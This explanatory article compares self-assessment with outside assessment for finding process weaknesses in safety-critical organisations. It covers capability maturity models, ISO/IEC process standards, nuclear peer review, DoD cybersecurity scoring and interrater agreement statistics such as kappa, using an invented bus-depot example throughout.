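# Outside assessment and self-assessment: which finds process weaknesses in safety-critical organisations?

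## What is a process assessment, and who carries it out?

In a process assessment, assessors compare how an organisation does its work with a written set of practices that the work ought to include. A process is any repeatable way of doing a job, such as approving a design change or deciding whether a system is safe to release. Assessors interview staff and read records to learn how the work is done. If staff skip a required practice, or carry it out only in part, the organisation has a process weakness. A finding is the assessors' written statement of that weakness, with the evidence for it.

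Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, hospitals and defence contractors use process assessments because failures in their work can kill people or cause very large losses. An organisation's own employees carry out a self-assessment, while people it does not employ carry out an outside assessment, regardless of who pays them. Many organisations use both, and people who rely on the results have reason to ask which method finds more of the existing weaknesses and how far to trust either.

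### Why assess the process as well as the product?

An invented bus company requires the mechanic who refits a wheel to tighten the nuts with a torque wrench, and a second mechanic to check them, because a loose wheel can kill someone. Both must sign the job card. At one depot only one mechanic works the night shift, so he signs once for himself and once in a colleague's name. He is careful, and no wheel has come off in six years. An inspector who tests every bus in the yard will find nothing wrong, but an assessor who compares the job cards with the staff roster will notice that the second signature belongs to someone who was off duty. The missing check will start to matter the first night the mechanic is tired or interrupted.

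Serious accidents are rare, so an accident record is slow to reveal weaknesses. Six years without a serious accident could mean that a bus depot is well run or that it has been lucky. Software is also hard to judge by testing, because testers can try only a small part of the situations that a large program will meet. In *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) assumed, but did not test, that the quality of a software product stems in large part from the quality of the process behind it. Even with a good process, the product can still be faulty. Perfect job cards at the bus depot are no help if the torque wrench reads wrongly, so a process assessment adds to product testing but cannot replace it.

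### The people who do the assessing

"Outside" covers several quite different arrangements. Three facts separate them: who employs the assessors, who picks them and who pays.

| Type of assessment | Who employs the assessors | Who chooses them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation itself | Its own managers | The organisation |
| Peer review | Other companies in the industry, or a joint industry body | Usually the industry body | The industry, through membership fees and the loan of staff |
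| Customer assessment | The customer, or a firm that the customer hires | The customer | The customer |
| Paid third-party audit | An audit or certification firm | Usually the organisation under audit, which picks the firm | Usually the organisation under audit |
| Government inspection | The state | The regulator | The state, which may recover the cost through licence fees |

Auditors usually classify assessments differently. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf, from second-party audits by customers and others with an interest in it, and third-party audits by independent bodies. The third-party class includes both certification firms and government regulators, even though their incentives differ because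 only the certification firm can lose a dissatisfied client. Similarly, a consultant hired to run a company's internal audit is a first-party auditor by ISO's definition but an outsider by the test of employment.

Insiders also differ in how independent they are of the work they check. *Independent Oversight* (Selting, 2018), a guideline that the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) developed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes four layers of checking at a typical nuclear company. Staff check their own and each other's work. Senior managers oversee whole functions. An independent oversight unit, which has no responsibility for the areas it examines, reports to the most senior officers or the board. Regulators and international reviewers form the outermost layer. Members of the oversight unit have considerable freedom from the managers they criticise, but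 the same company still pays them. Selting warns that people who stay too long in one post risk "home blindness", and suggests rotating experienced staff through the unit for two to four years.

Peer review is most developed in the nuclear industry. Plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, a WANO speaker told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. According to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO's reviews began two years later as a voluntary pilot, and members must now host them. The reviewers come from outside the host organisation. WANO says reviews take place every four years, with a follow-up visit after two.

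Who sees the result may matter as much as who pays for it. In *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003) compared the reviews that nuclear plants receive. WANO keeps its reports confidential, which they believe lets people at the plant speak more openly. IAEA missions are agreed at government level, and their results often become public. Their reports tend to be "quite diplomatic". Reviews that a utility commissions for itself can be franker still, but they lack an established form and are more exposed to hidden agendas. Regulators can intervene on what they find, so their visits are formal. These are the judgements of three researchers who knew the industry but had no count of findings to support them. Confidential reviews can still put pressure on companies. By 2017 WANO was sending the chief executive of each reviewed company a private numerical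 rating, its head told EPRI Journal (2017).

ASQ, the American quality society, notes that customer assessments tend to be more formal than internal audits because the result may affect a purchase. A supplier that admits a weakness to a customer may lose the contract, a risk it doesn't face, at least in principle, when it admits the weakness to its own improvement team.

Assessment teams can also combine insiders and outsiders. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, describes a 1996 assessment of software work at an aircraft manufacturer in Britain, where each process had one assessor from inside the company and one from outside. Such pairs are valuable to researchers because both assessors hear the same answers and differ mainly in whether they work for the company.

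### From contractor questionnaires to an international standard

Much of the measurable evidence on assessments comes from software because of a purchasing problem in the 1980s. The US armed services were buying more and more software and had no good way to tell a capable supplier from a poor one. The Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the defence department, for a method of judging suppliers. Watts Humphrey of the institute published a first framework, *Characterizing the Software Process*, in June 1987, and the method followed in September, with help from the MITRE Corporation.

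The questionnaire consisted of yes-or-no questions about the contractor's practices, and the answers placed the contractor on one of five levels of "process maturity". The lowest level, Initial, described a company with ill-defined procedures and controls. The next levels were Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. The contractors received the questions in advance but did not send in their answers with their bids. Instead, a trained team visited each contractor, normally for at least three working days, and asked for evidence to support the answers that counted most. Humphrey and colleagues wanted one team to visit all the competing bidders so that the interpretation would be the same for each. They also offered the questionnaire to companies that wished to assess themselves. These companies had good reason to look for their faults, whereas bidders had reason to hide them.

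The institute developed the scheme into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software. A capability maturity model is a published set of practices, arranged in levels, against which assessors rate an organisation. The institute later merged the CMM with related models for other kinds of engineering to form Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI).

By the mid-1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores in awarding contracts. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) observed that software organisations were under pressure to reach particular levels without adequate evidence for the assumptions behind them. Other public and proprietary models had also become common, and the international SPICE project (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) set out to bring them under one standard, which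 became ISO/IEC 15504. Its developers tested the drafts on real organisations, which was unusual for a software standard. These trials ran in phases, the first of which was complete in 1995. *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El Emam and Jung, 2000) explains them partly as a reply to critics who said that such standards rested on anecdote and expert opinion. Many of the figures on how well assessors agree exist only because of these trials.

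A newer family of standards, numbered from ISO/IEC 33001 upwards, has been replacing and extending the 15504 series. The standards are no longer confined to software.

### Capability levels, from 0 to 5

The current scale appears in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Process assessment — Process measurement framework for assessment of process capability* (2019). It differs from the 1987 scheme in having a level 0, and in giving each process its own level where the older scheme gave one to the organisation as a whole. The bus company's process of refitting wheels would climb it roughly like this:

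- Level 0, Incomplete. Mechanics refit wheels as they see fit, some nuts stay loose, and the process does not reliably achieve its purpose.
- Level 1, Performed. The wheels stay on. That may depend entirely on who happens to be on shift.
- Level 2, Managed. The depot plans the work. It names the people responsible, makes sure that they are competent, provides the time and tools, and keeps its job cards under control.
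- Level 3, Established. All depots work from one standard procedure, with agreed adjustments for, say, different axles. Somebody checks that they follow it and pursues each departure until the depot has put it right.
- Level 4, Predictable. The company measures nut tightness after a set distance on the road and knows the normal spread. When a depot drifts outside it, the company looks for the cause.
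- Level 5, Innovating. The company sets goals for improving the process, tries out a wrench that records every reading, and measures whether the change helped before it keeps it.

If the purpose of the process is simply to keep wheels on, the depot with one mechanic on the night shift can reach level 1 on its results. It would struggle to reach level 2, which requires the company to provide the people the work needs. The scale is designed so that assessors can detect this kind of gap while the results still look fine. Assessors follow set rules and calculations to turn evidence from interviews and job cards into a rating.

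According to the standard, a rating means that an organisation is capable of performing at that level, but does not guarantee that it will. ISO/IEC define capability as the ability of a process to meet current or projected business goals. Those goals may include safety, but the definition does not require them to.

### Detection, reliability and validity

Asking whether assessments "work" can mean at least three things, and people often quote evidence for one as though it settled the others.

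The natural measure of detection is the detection rate, the share of existing weaknesses that the assessors find. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a real organisation's weaknesses. Researchers can plant known faults in a test case, or compare earlier assessments with the findings of a later accident investigation. They can also send in a second team to see what the first one missed, but this gives only a comparison, since both teams may have missed the same weakness. A raw count of findings is a weaker guide than any of these, because some findings are trivial or mistaken and a team that writes down everything will always seem good at detection.

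Goldenson and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which the same measurement procedure yields the same results on repeated trials. Scores can shift because the assessment took place in a different week, the questionnaire asked about different things, or its questions were badly worded. Goldenson and colleagues thought the assessors probably account for a large proportion of the error. To measure that part, researchers have two assessors or teams rate the same evidence separately, then calculate how closely the ratings match, often with kappa, a statistic that allows for chance agreement.

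Assessors can agree with each other and still miss a weakness. Two assessors who read the night shift's job cards but never ask for the roster will agree that the second check takes place, and both will be wrong. Teams that disagree can also find most of the weaknesses between them. Suppose the bus company has ten weaknesses, one team finds four of them and another team finds four others. The teams agree on nothing and each has a detection rate of 40 per cent, but a manager who merges their lists knows about eight of the ten. That disagreement would be a serious problem for a buyer who has to choose between two suppliers on their scores, but it is useful to a manager who wants to fix the weaknesses.

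Validity, the extent to which a procedure measures what it claims to measure, is the hardest of the three to establish. The form that matters most in practice is predictive validity, the extent to which scores predict later performance. Goldenson and colleagues report a survey of 138 people from 56 software organisations in the United States and Canada that had been assessed. Among respondents from organisations at level 3, 80 per cent rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39 per cent at the lowest level. This is evidence of an association, but the respondents were rating their own employers, and most knew what level those employers had reached. Published case studies are weaker evidence still, as the same researchers point out, because organisations that fail to improve seldom publicise it.

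The survey covered schedules, budgets, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and staff morale, but not accidents. Good results on these six measures at a software company are little evidence of whether reactor crews or surgical teams with high assessment scores harm fewer people. Studies of that question need outcomes from workplaces where people get hurt. Accidents are rare there, which made process assessment attractive in the first place but also makes its results difficult to check.

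## How does an on-site appraisal turn evidence into a finding and a score?

An appraisal is a formal on-site assessment that follows a published method and ends in findings and ratings. The best-known method belongs to CMMI. Its older version, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), had three classes, and according to the CMMI Institute only class A produced official ratings. The current version has four types. In a benchmark appraisal, which is designed to give accurate and reliable results, the institute says a certified lead appraiser manages a team at the organisation's site. The institute's *CMMI Method Definition Document* contains the detailed rules.

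ISO/IEC (2015) published a more general set of minimum requirements as standard 33002 and confirmed it in 2026. The standard divides an assessment into planning, collecting data, validating the data, determining the results and reporting them. A company can also follow these requirements when it assesses itself, but many self-assessments are much less rigorous. A manager fills in a questionnaire about his own department and nobody checks the answers.

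To see what the formal steps add, suppose the bus company from the previous section has twelve depots and commissions an appraisal of how it refits wheels. At one depot, a mechanic still works the night shift alone and signs the job card twice.

### Scope and sampling

The sponsor, who commissions the assessment, has considerable power over it. Under ISO/IEC 33002, the sponsor finalises the scope and approves the plan. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) also put these decisions early in SCAMPI, and its handbook listed scope, cost and schedule before the choice of a team leader (SEI, 2001). So a fully independent team may still see only what the sponsor has decided to show it. If the bus company limits the appraisal to daytime work, even excellent assessors will not find the missing check.

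Sampling can miss the weakness even when the sponsor is honest. A team that picks three of the twelve depots at random has a 25 per cent chance of visiting the one with the single mechanic. If four depots had the same problem, the team would have about a 75 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. Site visits are therefore better at finding weaknesses shared by many sites than those confined to one.

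The amount of evidence the team needs depends on how the sponsor wants to use the ratings. In its guidance on the standard, ISO/IEC (2023) describes three classes of assessment. Class 1 should give enough confidence to compare different organisations, and class 2 enough to compare units or product lines within one organisation. Class 3 only indicates important risks and opportunities for improvement. ISO/IEC also warns against comparing an assessment of an organisation's best practice with an assessment of typical practice.

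A self-assessment has an advantage here, because sending a questionnaire to all twelve depots costs little more than sending it to three. But the manager of the depot with the short-staffed night shift may answer that two mechanics check every wheel because that is the procedure, and he may believe his staff follow it.

### Selecting the team

A SCAMPI class A appraisal required a team of at least four people, including the leader. A team can examine more evidence than one person, and its members can challenge each other's interpretations.

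ISO/IEC 33002 requires the plan to record how independent the assessing body, the lead assessor and the other team members are. ISO/IEC gives typical examples of the four categories:

- Category A is a fully independent third party.
- Category B has a lead assessor from an outside body, but other members of the team may come from the organisation under assessment.
- Category C is an internal group with its own reporting line, such as a quality assurance department.
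- Category D is an internal consultant who helps to improve the processes and then assesses them, or an internal team that conducts a self-assessment.

In Category B, insiders may collect the data for the outside leader to verify. A reader who sees an outside firm's name on the report could easily assume that outsiders collected all of it. If the bus company's own staff choose which job cards to copy, the leader can check those cards thoroughly and still never see one from the night shift.

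Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. ISO/IEC lists both an internal assessor's incentives and a consultant's long-term relationship with the organisation among the things to consider when comparing results. Certification is meant to make assessors competent, but it doesn't remove any wish to be hired again.

In a typical self-assessment, the raters know the people whose work they rate. They may already know which shift is short of staff, which an outsider would have to discover. They may also like a night mechanic, know that he is careful, and be reluctant to write down something that could get him fired.

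### Document review and interviews

Assessors usually start with documents, which show what the organisation intends to do and what it has recorded. In a verification appraisal, the organisation lists the documents that match each required practice, and the team checks the list. In a discovery appraisal, the team does most of the searching itself. Verification saves the team time, but the organisation chooses what to present. A discovery team is more likely to ask for something nobody prepared, such as the staff roster.

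Document review is good at finding missing procedures and records but poor at exposing false records. The night shift's job cards, for example, carry two signatures and look just like the day shift's.

Interviews can fill this gap. *Automotive SPICE*, a guide by the engineering software company MathWorks to the version of SPICE that carmakers use, names two sources of evidence: work products, and testimony from managers and the people who do the work. Workers' accounts may differ from those of their managers. For example, a depot manager is likely to describe the procedure, while a mechanic can describe how the work is done on a night shift.

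The night mechanic has to be willing to speak openly, however. ISO/IEC advises managers to encourage staff to be open and assessors to protect confidentiality, because participants are well placed to identify weaknesses. Its guidance says that the purpose is to improve the process and that assessors should not blame individuals. Protecting the mechanic from exposure and blame is hard at the bus company, because he is the only one who works nights and any finding about false signatures points to him.

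A questionnaire skips both steps or reduces them to a tick. It cannot ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds too smooth.

### Corroboration

Next the team checks, as ISO/IEC 33002 requires, whether the evidence is objective, sufficient and representative of the whole scope, and whether the data are consistent. The night shift's job cards do not match the roster, so its data fail the consistency check, and the team can establish the weakness without anyone admitting it.

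A second source strengthens a finding only if it could have contradicted the first. If a mechanic and his manager both repeat what they learned on the same training course, they count as one source. Assessors therefore prefer to compare different kinds of evidence, such as a record with an interview, or an interview with a demonstration.

A strict rule that findings need corroboration generally makes false findings rarer and missed weaknesses more common, unless the team has time to follow up every lead. Suppose a mechanic tells an assessor in confidence that his depot sometimes lends out its torque wrench and tightens the nuts by feel, but no record or colleague confirms it. A strict team will leave this out of its findings, which protects the company from gossip but also lets a real weakness go unreported. Insiders who have seen that the wrench is missing don't need a second source.

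The US Department of Defense (DoD) grades its confidence in contractors' cybersecurity scores by how thoroughly they were checked. DoD (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to a contractor's self-assessment because the contractor generated the score itself. If trained DoD staff review the contractor's written security plan, confidence rises to "Medium". For "High" confidence, they must also examine evidence such as recent scan results, or watch a demonstration of the login controls. They may do this by video, but DoD prefers a site visit because a virtual assessment leaves some requirements undemonstrated or untested.

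### From evidence to a capability level

With the evidence in hand, assessors rate process attributes. A process attribute is a property such as whether the company provides the people and tools that the work needs. In the current measurement standard, ISO/IEC (2019) assigns one attribute to level 1, two to level 2 and three to level 3, and lists the outcomes that assessors should look for under each. The standard scale has four ratings:

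| Rating | Extent of achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15 per cent |
| Partially achieved | More than 15 and up to 50 per cent |
| Largely achieved | More than 50 and up to 85 per cent |
| Fully achieved | More than 85 and up to 100 per cent |

The percentages look like measurements but they express a judgement. Nothing on a job card reads "70 per cent".

To reach a given level, a process needs a rating of largely or fully achieved on every attribute of that level, as MathWorks explains. It also needs "fully achieved" on every attribute of the levels beneath. Suppose the bus company's assessors arrive at these ratings for refitting wheels across all twelve depots:

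| Level | Attribute, in plain terms | Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wheels stay on | 95% | Fully |
| 2 | The company plans the work and provides people and tools | 90% | Fully |
| 2 | Records are reliable and under control | 70% | Largely |
| 3 | A standard procedure exists | 95% | Fully |
| 3 | Depots put the procedure into use | 80% | Largely |
| 3 | The company checks compliance and corrects departures | 60% | Largely |

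The process is at level 2. All three level 3 attributes are good enough, but the records are only largely achieved, and level 3 requires everything below it to be fully achieved. If the assessors had rated the records at 86 per cent, the process would have reached level 3 with nothing else changed, while a rating of 50 per cent would have dropped it to level 1. Between 51 and 85 per cent, the company could improve its records a great deal without changing the level.

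The 90 per cent for people and tools also obscures a weakness at one depot. Eleven of the twelve depots (92 per cent) provide a second mechanic on every shift, so a rating of "fully achieved" is easy to defend, but at the twelfth nobody makes the second check at night. The top band allows a shortfall of almost 15 per cent, and that shortfall can include a safety weakness.

Assessors don't have to average in this way. ISO/IEC tells them to base their judgement on information from every instance of a process, and ISO/IEC 33002 requires the documented method to identify how they combine ratings. They could rate each depot separately, or decide that one missing safety check outweighs eleven good depots. A reader who sees only the final level will not know which approach they used.

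The car industry uses the same framework. *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (VDA, 2023), from the German automotive industry association, and the preview of its successor (VDA, 2026) both reproduce material from the 2019 measurement standard. The association also publishes a separate book of guidelines for rating every process in the model, evidently because the shared scale leaves room for interpretation. In the preface to the latest edition, VDA (2026) explains that it revised the guidelines to improve the quality and comparability of results.

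### Consensus, draft findings and the report

Suppose one assessor puts the bus company's records at 80 per cent and another at 45, so the first gives "largely achieved" and the second "partially achieved". If they write down their ratings before they talk, they can see the gap and have to explain it. Only the second assessor may have read the roster. If the leader announces a rating first, the others may go along with it and the roster may never be discussed.

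ISO/IEC 33002 requires the plan to set out how the team will reach an agreed rating where one is needed, and the team to keep a trail from each rating back to its evidence. The trail matters because a sponsor who sees only an agreed rating of "largely achieved" can't tell whether the team agreed from the start or compromised after a long argument. A manager who completes a questionnaire alone has no second rating to compare with his own, so he gets no warning when he has misread the evidence.

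Assessors then discuss their draft findings with staff. ISO/IEC recommends doing this openly during the assessment so that the output is meaningful to the organisation. Staff can correct plain mistakes, for example by showing that the second mechanic was on a neighbouring depot's roster that night and had come over to help. But they can also persuade assessors to weaken a true finding until it is too vague to act on. DoD gives contractors 14 business days after a medium or high assessment to supply more information or rebut the findings. A written rebuttal at least leaves a record of what changed and why.

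The final report goes to the sponsor. Under ISO/IEC 33002 it must give the results, the class of assessment, the assessors' names and roles, the dates and, where applicable, the team's independence. Opportunities for improvement are required only "if applicable", so a report can consist largely of ratings. A manager at the bus company couldn't work out what to fix from "Level 2", but could act on a finding that one depot has no second check at night, with the cards and roster as evidence. Self-assessments often record only the score, so only the person who filled in the form knows the reasons for it.

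### Subtracting from 110

US defence contractors face another kind of scoring. If they handle certain sensitive but unclassified government information, they must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. DoD starts every contractor at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement that the contractor does not meet. The weight depends on the damage that could follow:

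| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Limit system access to authorised users |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Prevent reuse of identifiers for a defined period |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Multi-factor authentication; validated encryption |
| No score possible | 1 | Have a system security plan |

A contractor that fails everything except the security plan loses 210 + 42 + 51 + 10 = 313 points and ends at −203. A contractor without a security plan gets no score, because the assessors have nothing to assess. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the online text of the federal rule as of June 2026, keeps the same weights for level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's newer scheme for checking contractors.

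A contractor with ten unmet requirements worth 5 points each, six worth 3 and twelve worth 1 loses 50 + 18 + 12 = 80 points and scores 30. That looks very low for a company that meets 82 of the 110 requirements, about 75 per cent. If all 28 unmet requirements had been worth 1 point each, the company would have scored 82.

A score of 30 can describe very different companies. It could come from sixteen failures worth 5 points each, or from sixty failures that were nearly all minor. A buyer can't tell which from DoD's supplier database, because it shows the total without the value for each requirement. DoD also uses the same scoring for all three levels of assessment, so a 30 from a self-assessment and a 30 from a site visit differ only in the label beside them.

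This method gives assessors less room to be generous than the four-point scale. A contractor that has introduced multi-factor authentication for 75 per cent of its planned rollout has not met the requirement, even if it has a plan to finish, whereas the four-point scale would rate it "largely achieved". For partial work on this requirement or on encryption, the contractor may lose 3 points instead of 5. Under the current rule in eCFR, a requirement is "not met" if even one of its applicable objectives fails, and drafts and working papers do not count as evidence.

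Applying the exceptions still requires judgement. DoD counts a requirement as implemented if the only problem is a "temporary deficiency" that arose after implementation and the contractor is properly working on it. For example, a software patch may invalidate previously approved encryption. The methodology sets no time limit beyond what is reasonable. An unfinished rollout loses points, but a finished rollout with persistent problems on a few machines does not. In a self-assessment the contractor decides which of these it has, whereas an on-site assessor can ask for the list of machines.

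The contractor's own answers still shape the outside assessment, because a high assessment starts with the contractor scoring itself. The assessors review that score, read the documents, discuss them with the contractor and check that the security measures work as the plan describes. The self-score gives the assessors a list of claims to test. If they find that a requirement the contractor scored as met is unmet, they have found a weakness that the self-assessment missed or concealed. But they also start from what the contractor chose to include, so if a system is missing from the security plan, they may never think to look for it.

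## How closely do trained assessors agree with one another?

Rating takes judgement, so two careful assessors can read the same job cards and disagree. This makes it harder to compare self-assessment with outside assessment. If a depot manager rates his records "largely achieved" and an outside assessor rates them "partially achieved", the manager may be too generous, but two outside assessors might have differed by just as much. To find out how much difference to expect, researchers measure how closely separate ratings of the same evidence match, which they call interrater agreement.

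### Kappa

The obvious measure is the percentage of ratings on which the two agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Two assessors who each approve 90 per cent of practices, chosen at random, will still agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed, allows for this. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, gives the formula:

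kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the pair achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose the bus company sends one of its own assessors and one outsider to a depot. They look at 40 practices together, and each separately judges every practice adequate or inadequate.

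| | Outsider: adequate | Outsider: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: adequate | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Insider: inadequate | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The insider and the outsider agree on 30 of the 40 practices, or 75 per cent. The insider rates 80 per cent of the practices adequate and the outsider 65 per cent. If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, both would have said "adequate" 52 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.65) and "inadequate" 7 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.35). Chance agreement is therefore 59 per cent, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.39.

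Many researchers interpret kappa with a table by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". By that table, the pair at the depot have only fair agreement. Landis and Koch conceded that their cut-off points were arbitrary.

Kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements. The insider was more generous in eight of the ten disagreements, and the outsider in two. If neither assessor were more lenient than the other, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A sign test shows that the insider would then be more generous in eight or more of the ten about 5 per cent of the time, and that a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The result is fair evidence of bias if the researcher had predicted a generous insider, and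 weaker evidence if the researcher had made no prediction.

If the ten disagreements had been split evenly, with five in each direction, the pair would still have agreed on 75 per cent of the practices and kappa would have been 0.37, almost the same as before. So kappa can't be used to tell whether one assessor is biased. The company needs to know this because it can correct for an assessor who is always generous, but if the disagreements go both ways, it needs clearer definitions or more evidence.

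Neither statistic shows which assessor is right. The insider judged 8 practices inadequate and the outsider 14, and their combined list has 16. Kappa is 0.39 whichever of these are real weaknesses. If all 16 are real, the outsider found 88 per cent of them and the insider 50 per cent. If only the insider's 8 are real, the insider found them all, while the outsider missed 2 and added 8 false ones.

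### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose that at a better-run depot, both assessors approve 36 of the 40 practices, and each finds fault with two that the other approves. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero (−0.05) because two people who each approve 95 per cent of practices would agree about that often by chance.

Statisticians call this a paradox, but the low figure does point to a real problem. The two assessors reported four weaknesses between them and agreed on none. Nearly all their agreement was about practices in good order, which is of little use to a manager who wants a list of what to fix. But the figure rests on very few cases, and kappa would have risen to 0.36 if the insider had also noticed one of the outsider's two weaknesses. A kappa from a depot where almost everything is fine therefore needs careful reading, preferably alongside the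 full table.

Basic kappa has another limitation when the scale has more than two points. It counts a disagreement between "fully achieved" and "largely achieved" as just as serious as one between "fully achieved" and "not achieved". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. Another option is the intraclass correlation, which treats the ratings as numbers and calculates the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the things rated.

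Suppose the insider rates three of the bus company's processes 2, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale, and the outsider rates them 1, 2 and 3. They never give a process the same rating, so kappa is negative. But the outsider's ratings are all exactly one point lower, so both assessors find the same differences between the processes. The variance between the processes is 1 and the variance between the assessors is 0.5, so the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between assessors gives 1.

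The right version depends on how the ratings will be used. A manager who wants to know which process is weakest can ignore the constant difference, as long as the same people rate all three. The difference matters when a buyer compares suppliers rated by different assessors, because having the stricter assessor could lose a supplier the contract. According to *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, choosing among the versions is complicated, and researchers often misunderstand the distinction between raters who are the only ones of interest and raters who represent a wider pool.

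Park and Jung (2003), in *Evaluating interrater agreement with intraclass correlation coefficient in SPICE-based software process assessment*, introduced the intraclass correlation to the field because of the kappa paradoxes. It worked in some, but not all, of the cases where kappa did not. One difficulty is that if all the processes are about equally good, the intraclass correlation will be low even if assessors are nearly always within a point of each other, because there is hardly any real variation for them to detect.

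### An insider and an outsider in the same interviews

El Emam and colleagues used the 1996 assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer to compare insiders with outsiders directly. The assessors looked at projects in which fifty of the company's 5,000 employees wrote software for test rigs, which engineers use to test an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. Some of the tests would have been dangerous or impossible in flight, so the rigs had to work correctly.

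Three outsiders and five insiders took part. For each process, one outsider and one insider interviewed a member of staff together. They shared the questions but took separate notes, and each wrote down a rating on a four-point scale before they discussed their ratings. They covered 15 processes, three of which they assessed on three projects each, making 21 process instances (one process as one project or department carries it out).

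The researchers wanted kappa to be above 0.4, which they considered the minimum for a reasonably rigorous assessment. It also had to be far enough above 0.4 that luck was an unlikely explanation, so a process with few ratings, or with ratings that hardly varied, could fail with a fairly high kappa. Nine of the 15 processes passed. The pairs agreed perfectly on four of these, and kappa for the other five ran from 0.62 to 0.92. The remaining six failed:

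| Process | Same rating given | Kappa | Pattern in the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining systems and software | 16% | −0.13 | Insider lower |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | Outsider lower |
| Writing the software | 57% | 0.33 | None |
| Defining the standard process | 50% | 0.37 | Outsider lower |
| Peer review of work | 74% | 0.50 | None |
| Integrating and testing software | 94% | 0.65 | Ratings hardly varied |

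The last row, integration and testing, is an example of the kappa paradox. The two assessors agreed 93 per cent of the time, but kappa was low because they gave nearly everything the same rating. Another pair, who rated how versions of the software were managed, agreed just as often and had a kappa of 0.92, which is possible only if they used much more of the scale. The low kappa for integration and testing is not evidence that assessors disagree.

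El Emam and colleagues ran sign tests on the other five failures and found a consistent bias in three. On maintenance, the insider gave much lower ratings than the outsider, so we should not assume that insiders always protect their employer. This insider was a senior manager and the company's chief systems designer. He may have known about problems that did not come up in the interview, or he may have had higher standards.

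In the other two cases the insider gave higher ratings than the outsider, as people usually expect. But the same outsider rated both processes, so that one person's strictness could explain both results. The insider who rated quality assurance defended his higher ratings by saying that he had inside information, some of which the interviewees had not mentioned. The researchers took this as bias towards the organisation, but he may equally have been right, and the outsider may have missed something. Both assessors were required to rate the same evidence, but the design could not remove the insider's prior knowledge.

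Three biased pairs are too few to establish the direction of the bias, which would require much larger comparisons of self-ratings with outside ratings. But they do show that the choice of assessor can change the result substantially. El Emam and colleagues concluded that relying on only one type of assessor risks a biased result, and recommended that assessors of both types discuss their ratings and agree on a final one.

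The researchers also checked whether the scale was causing confusion. They merged "fully" with "largely" adequate and "partially" with "not" adequate, then recalculated kappa for the two categories. For writing the software, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.68. That pair of assessors mostly agreed on whether a practice was good enough and disagreed on how good or bad it was. For quality assurance, kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and the pair put 28 per cent of the practices in opposite categories. This second kind of disagreement matters more to a manager because it determines whether a weakness gets into the report at all.

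### How far the aircraft result reaches

All the data came from one assessment at one company. There were eight assessors, so one person's habits could affect several processes. Each process had between 13 and 54 rated practices, so some of the kappas are imprecise.

The insiders were also unlike most people who fill in a self-assessment. They had taken a five-day course on the method the week before, and the researchers did not let them assess projects they had worked on. Because the study compared outsiders with trained, semi-independent insiders, the gap at a typical depot could well be wider.

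Tiredness might have made the ratings less consistent as the days went on. El Emam and colleagues found no difference in agreement between the processes rated in the first day and a half and those rated on the final day. But they acknowledged that their sample gave them less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so this result is only weak evidence that tiredness made no difference.

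In all the SPICE trials of agreement, the two assessors sat in the same interviews, so each heard the answers to the other's questions. At the bus depot, if the outsider asks for the staff roster, the insider sees it too, and both may then rate the second check as inadequate. If they had visited separately, one of them might never have asked for it. The trials therefore tested whether people rate the same evidence alike, but not whether two separate assessments would collect the same evidence. Agreement on that is likely to be lower.

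The researchers had good practical reasons for this design. Interviewing everyone twice would have cost much more, and staff might have learned from the first interview what the second team wanted to hear. But as a result, the trials leave out much of what makes one assessment differ from another.

### Two outsiders at a drug company

An earlier study, *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues, 1997), reported on two assessments in which two independent teams rated the same processes. Agreement was generally at least moderate, and almost perfect once the researchers allowed for the severity of each disagreement. When the teams disagreed, their ratings evidently tended to differ by one step rather than two or three. Software design and quality management appeared in both the 1997 study and the aircraft study, and reached the threshold each time.

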